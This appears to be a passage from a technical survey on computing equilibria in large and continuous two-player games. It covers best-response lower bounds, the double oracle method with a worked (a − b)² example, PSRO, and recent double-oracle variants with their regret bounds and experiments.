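The square root comes from local search, where we look for the lowest of N points with a helper who, given any point, names a slightly lower one. Starting from an arbitrary point, this could take N steps. If we sample √N points at random and start from the lowest, only about √N points are likely to be lower, so about √N steps remain. David Aldous showed in 1983 that this is essentially the best strategy for some problems. Hazan and Koren's lower bound uses a game in which each best response is one such step.

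Their algorithm has the same two parts. An action is the leader in a round if it has the lowest total loss so far. A random sample of about √N actions probably contains one of the last √N leaders, and the algorithm follows that action until it has led for the last time. After that, at most √N different actions can lead, and a second procedure tracks them.

The improvement is mainly theoretical. With the printed constants, a million actions per side, ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, the √N algorithm needs about 15 trillion rounds. Exponential weights over the full list needs 2,764 rounds and 2.8 billion payoff evaluations. At this accuracy, the √N algorithm has the better guarantee only above about 50 trillion actions per side.

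The lower bound matters more, because it applies to any method that uses best responses and payoffs for both players. A game with N actions per side has a sequential fat-shattering dimension s of at most log₂ N, since a dimension of s requires 2ˢ different actions. The hard games therefore take time of at least about 2^(s/2), and any bound that depends only on s and ε must grow exponentially in s. The lower bound goes to infinity with N, so when both players have infinitely many actions, finding an approximate equilibrium with exact best-response oracles requires further structure in the game.

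*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) avoids the lower bound with a stronger oracle, which adds a random amount to each action's total payoff before choosing the best one. With this oracle, a player has a total regret of order √(T ln N), and the running time per round depends on T but not on N. The paper also studies games in which r unknown actions always beat all the others. Every best reply in such a game is one of those r actions, so adding best replies to a list never adds any of the others. The player's average regret is then of order √(r³ ln r/T), even for swap regret, a stricter measure that compares the player with one who consistently replaced each action by another. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.1 with r = 10 takes about 230,000 rounds, regardless of the number of other actions.

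### Double oracle

The growing lists come from an older method for large finite games, the double oracle algorithm of McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003). In each iteration it computes an exact equilibrium of the game restricted to the current lists, usually with a linear program. Each player's oracle then finds the best reply, among all actions, to the opponent's restricted mixture, and both replies join the lists. The payoffs of the two replies are an upper and a lower bound on the value. Their difference is the duality gap of the restricted equilibrium, so the algorithm can stop once it is small enough. Assos and colleagues describe their algorithm as a variant in which the players take turns. Their algorithm adds more actions per turn because it solves a whole game against the opponent's list each time.

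In a small example, A = B = [0,1] and u(a,b) = (a − b)². The minimiser wants to be close to the maximiser, who wants to be far away. The value is 1/4, reached when the minimiser plays 1/2 and the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. If both players start from 0, double oracle goes through these steps.

| Iteration | Minimiser's list | Maximiser's list | Restricted equilibrium | Upper and lower bound |
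|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 against 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 against 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | even mixtures | 1/2 and 1/4 |
| 4 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 against a mixture of 0 and 1 | 1/4 and between 3/16 and 1/4 |

The lower bound in the last row depends on which optimal solution the linear program solver returns. When the minimiser's list is 0, 1/2, 1, the maximiser can play b = 1 with any probability q between 1/4 and 3/4, because all of these secure 1/4 in the restricted game. In the full game the minimiser replies with a = q, which gives a payoff of q(1 − q). If the solver returns q = 1/2, the run ends with an exact equilibrium. If it returns q = 1/4, the gap is 1/16 and the algorithm adds 1/4 to the minimiser's list. Later iterations then narrow the range of possible q around 1/2.

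Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that double oracle finds an ε-equilibrium in finitely many iterations whenever the payoff is continuous and both action sets are compact. The restricted equilibrium already protects against old replies, so a new reply close to an old one gains almost nothing. A compact set cannot hold infinitely many points that are all far apart, so only finitely many new replies can gain more than a small amount.

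They leave the speed of convergence open, but the same reasoning gives a rough bound if the payoff changes by at most L per unit of either action. While the gap exceeds ε, at least one of the two replies gains more than ε/2, so it lies more than ε/(2L) from every action on that player's list. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, these replies are more than 0.025 apart. An interval of length 1 holds at most 40 of them per player, so double oracle stops within about 80 iterations on a one-dimensional game. In ten dimensions the bound is about 10¹⁶, which is no better than a grid.

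Adam and colleagues' experiments suggest that double oracle often does much better than this. It converged much faster than fictitious play in two games, one with a polynomial payoff and another with a wavier one. In the second game it ended with a mixture of four actions, while fictitious play spread its probability over a range of actions, with peaks near those four.

They also ran it on a smoothed version of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their armies over several battlefields and a player needs a lead of c to win a battlefield outright. With three equal battlefields, starting from the three allocations that put the whole army in one place was much faster than starting from a random allocation. When the starting lists contained every allocation on a grid with spacing c, the first restricted equilibrium was already an equilibrium of the full game.

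### Learned replies on both sides

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO adapts double oracle to games too large for exact replies. Each action is a complete policy, such as a neural network that plays the game, and PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train each new reply against the opponent's current mixture. In practice, PSRO also solves the restricted game only approximately. AlphaStar, a related system, trained a league of agents for the video game StarCraft II in this way.

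In PSRO, the weaknesses of a learned oracle affect both players' guarantees. When one player has finitely many actions, a program can check the infinite player's guarantee exactly by averaging recorded payoffs. With two infinite players, each guarantee is a maximum or minimum over an infinite set, which a program can't enumerate. The gap that PSRO measures is therefore only a lower bound on the true gap, and two weak oracles can make it small even when the true gap is large.

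A separate problem is the computation needed to solve a new restricted game after every addition. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact solution with exponential weights over the current list. Whenever the best reply to the opponent's recent play is missing from the list, the player adds it and restarts with equal weights. After T rounds, the player's average regret is at most √(k ln k/(2T)), where k is the final length of its list. For k = 20, the bound guarantees a regret of 0.05 after about 12,000 rounds. Exponential weights over a million actions needs only 2,764 rounds, but it updates a million weights in each round instead of at most 20. The bound helps only if k stays small, and in the worst case the list grows to include every action.

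The factor k comes from the restarts, because each one discards what the player has learned. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) avoid this in *Virtual Double Oracle* by giving a new action the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes only one extra calculation because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so the action's total payoff over t past rounds is t times its payoff against the opponent's average play. Suppose two actions have weights 2 and 1, and the new action's reconstructed weight is 3. The player then uses probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would set all three to 1/3.

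Each addition still weakens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues measure this effect by the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight grows, here ln 2. If these logarithms sum to at most a constant times k, the duality gap is of order √(k/T), without the logarithmic factor. This gap counts only deviations to actions already on the lists, so the theorem does not limit what a player might gain by switching to an action that the oracle never returned.

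They tested the method on two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, and on Goofspiel-4, a bidding game with four cards per player. In Kuhn poker, the lists contained an exact equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls per player, compared with about 55 for the version that restarts. They also tried dividing the reconstructed history by a discount, so that old rounds influence the new weights less. With exact replies, the best discount was small or unnecessary in the poker games, but 50 for the average play in Goofspiel-4.

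The results changed when the oracle's replies were inexact. In one test, its policy made a random move with probability 0.1 at each decision. In another, it replied to ten sampled opponents instead of the whole mixture. With these replies, the undiscounted method did worse than restarting in Leduc poker and Goofspiel-4, while a discount of 50 did best. The undiscounted method gives full weight to early rounds, which are misleading because they are played against poor replies. These comparisons somewhat favour the discounted version, because Wang and colleagues chose the best discount for each game after seeing the results.

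In *Incremental Multiple Oracle*, Martin and Sandholm (2026) give each player a fixed number of actions instead of a growing list. In every iteration, the algorithm shifts the probabilities slightly to make the current mixtures harder to exploit, and moves the actions that are currently best replies slightly in the direction that raises their payoff. It therefore uses constant memory and needs neither an exact solver nor a global search. They tested it on seven games with continuous actions, including the (a − b)² game above, Colonel Blotto and several auctions. The final mixtures were hard to exploit, as measured by a search over a fine grid, when the number of actions was large enough.

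The method has no guarantee, and small steps can end at a local maximum that is not the best response. In the (a − b)² game, suppose the minimiser plays 0.4. A maximiser who starts at b = 0.1 and improves gradually ends at b = 0 with a payoff of 0.16, although b = 1 would give 0.36. A maximiser with several actions spread over the interval is more likely to have one that starts above 0.4 and moves to 1.
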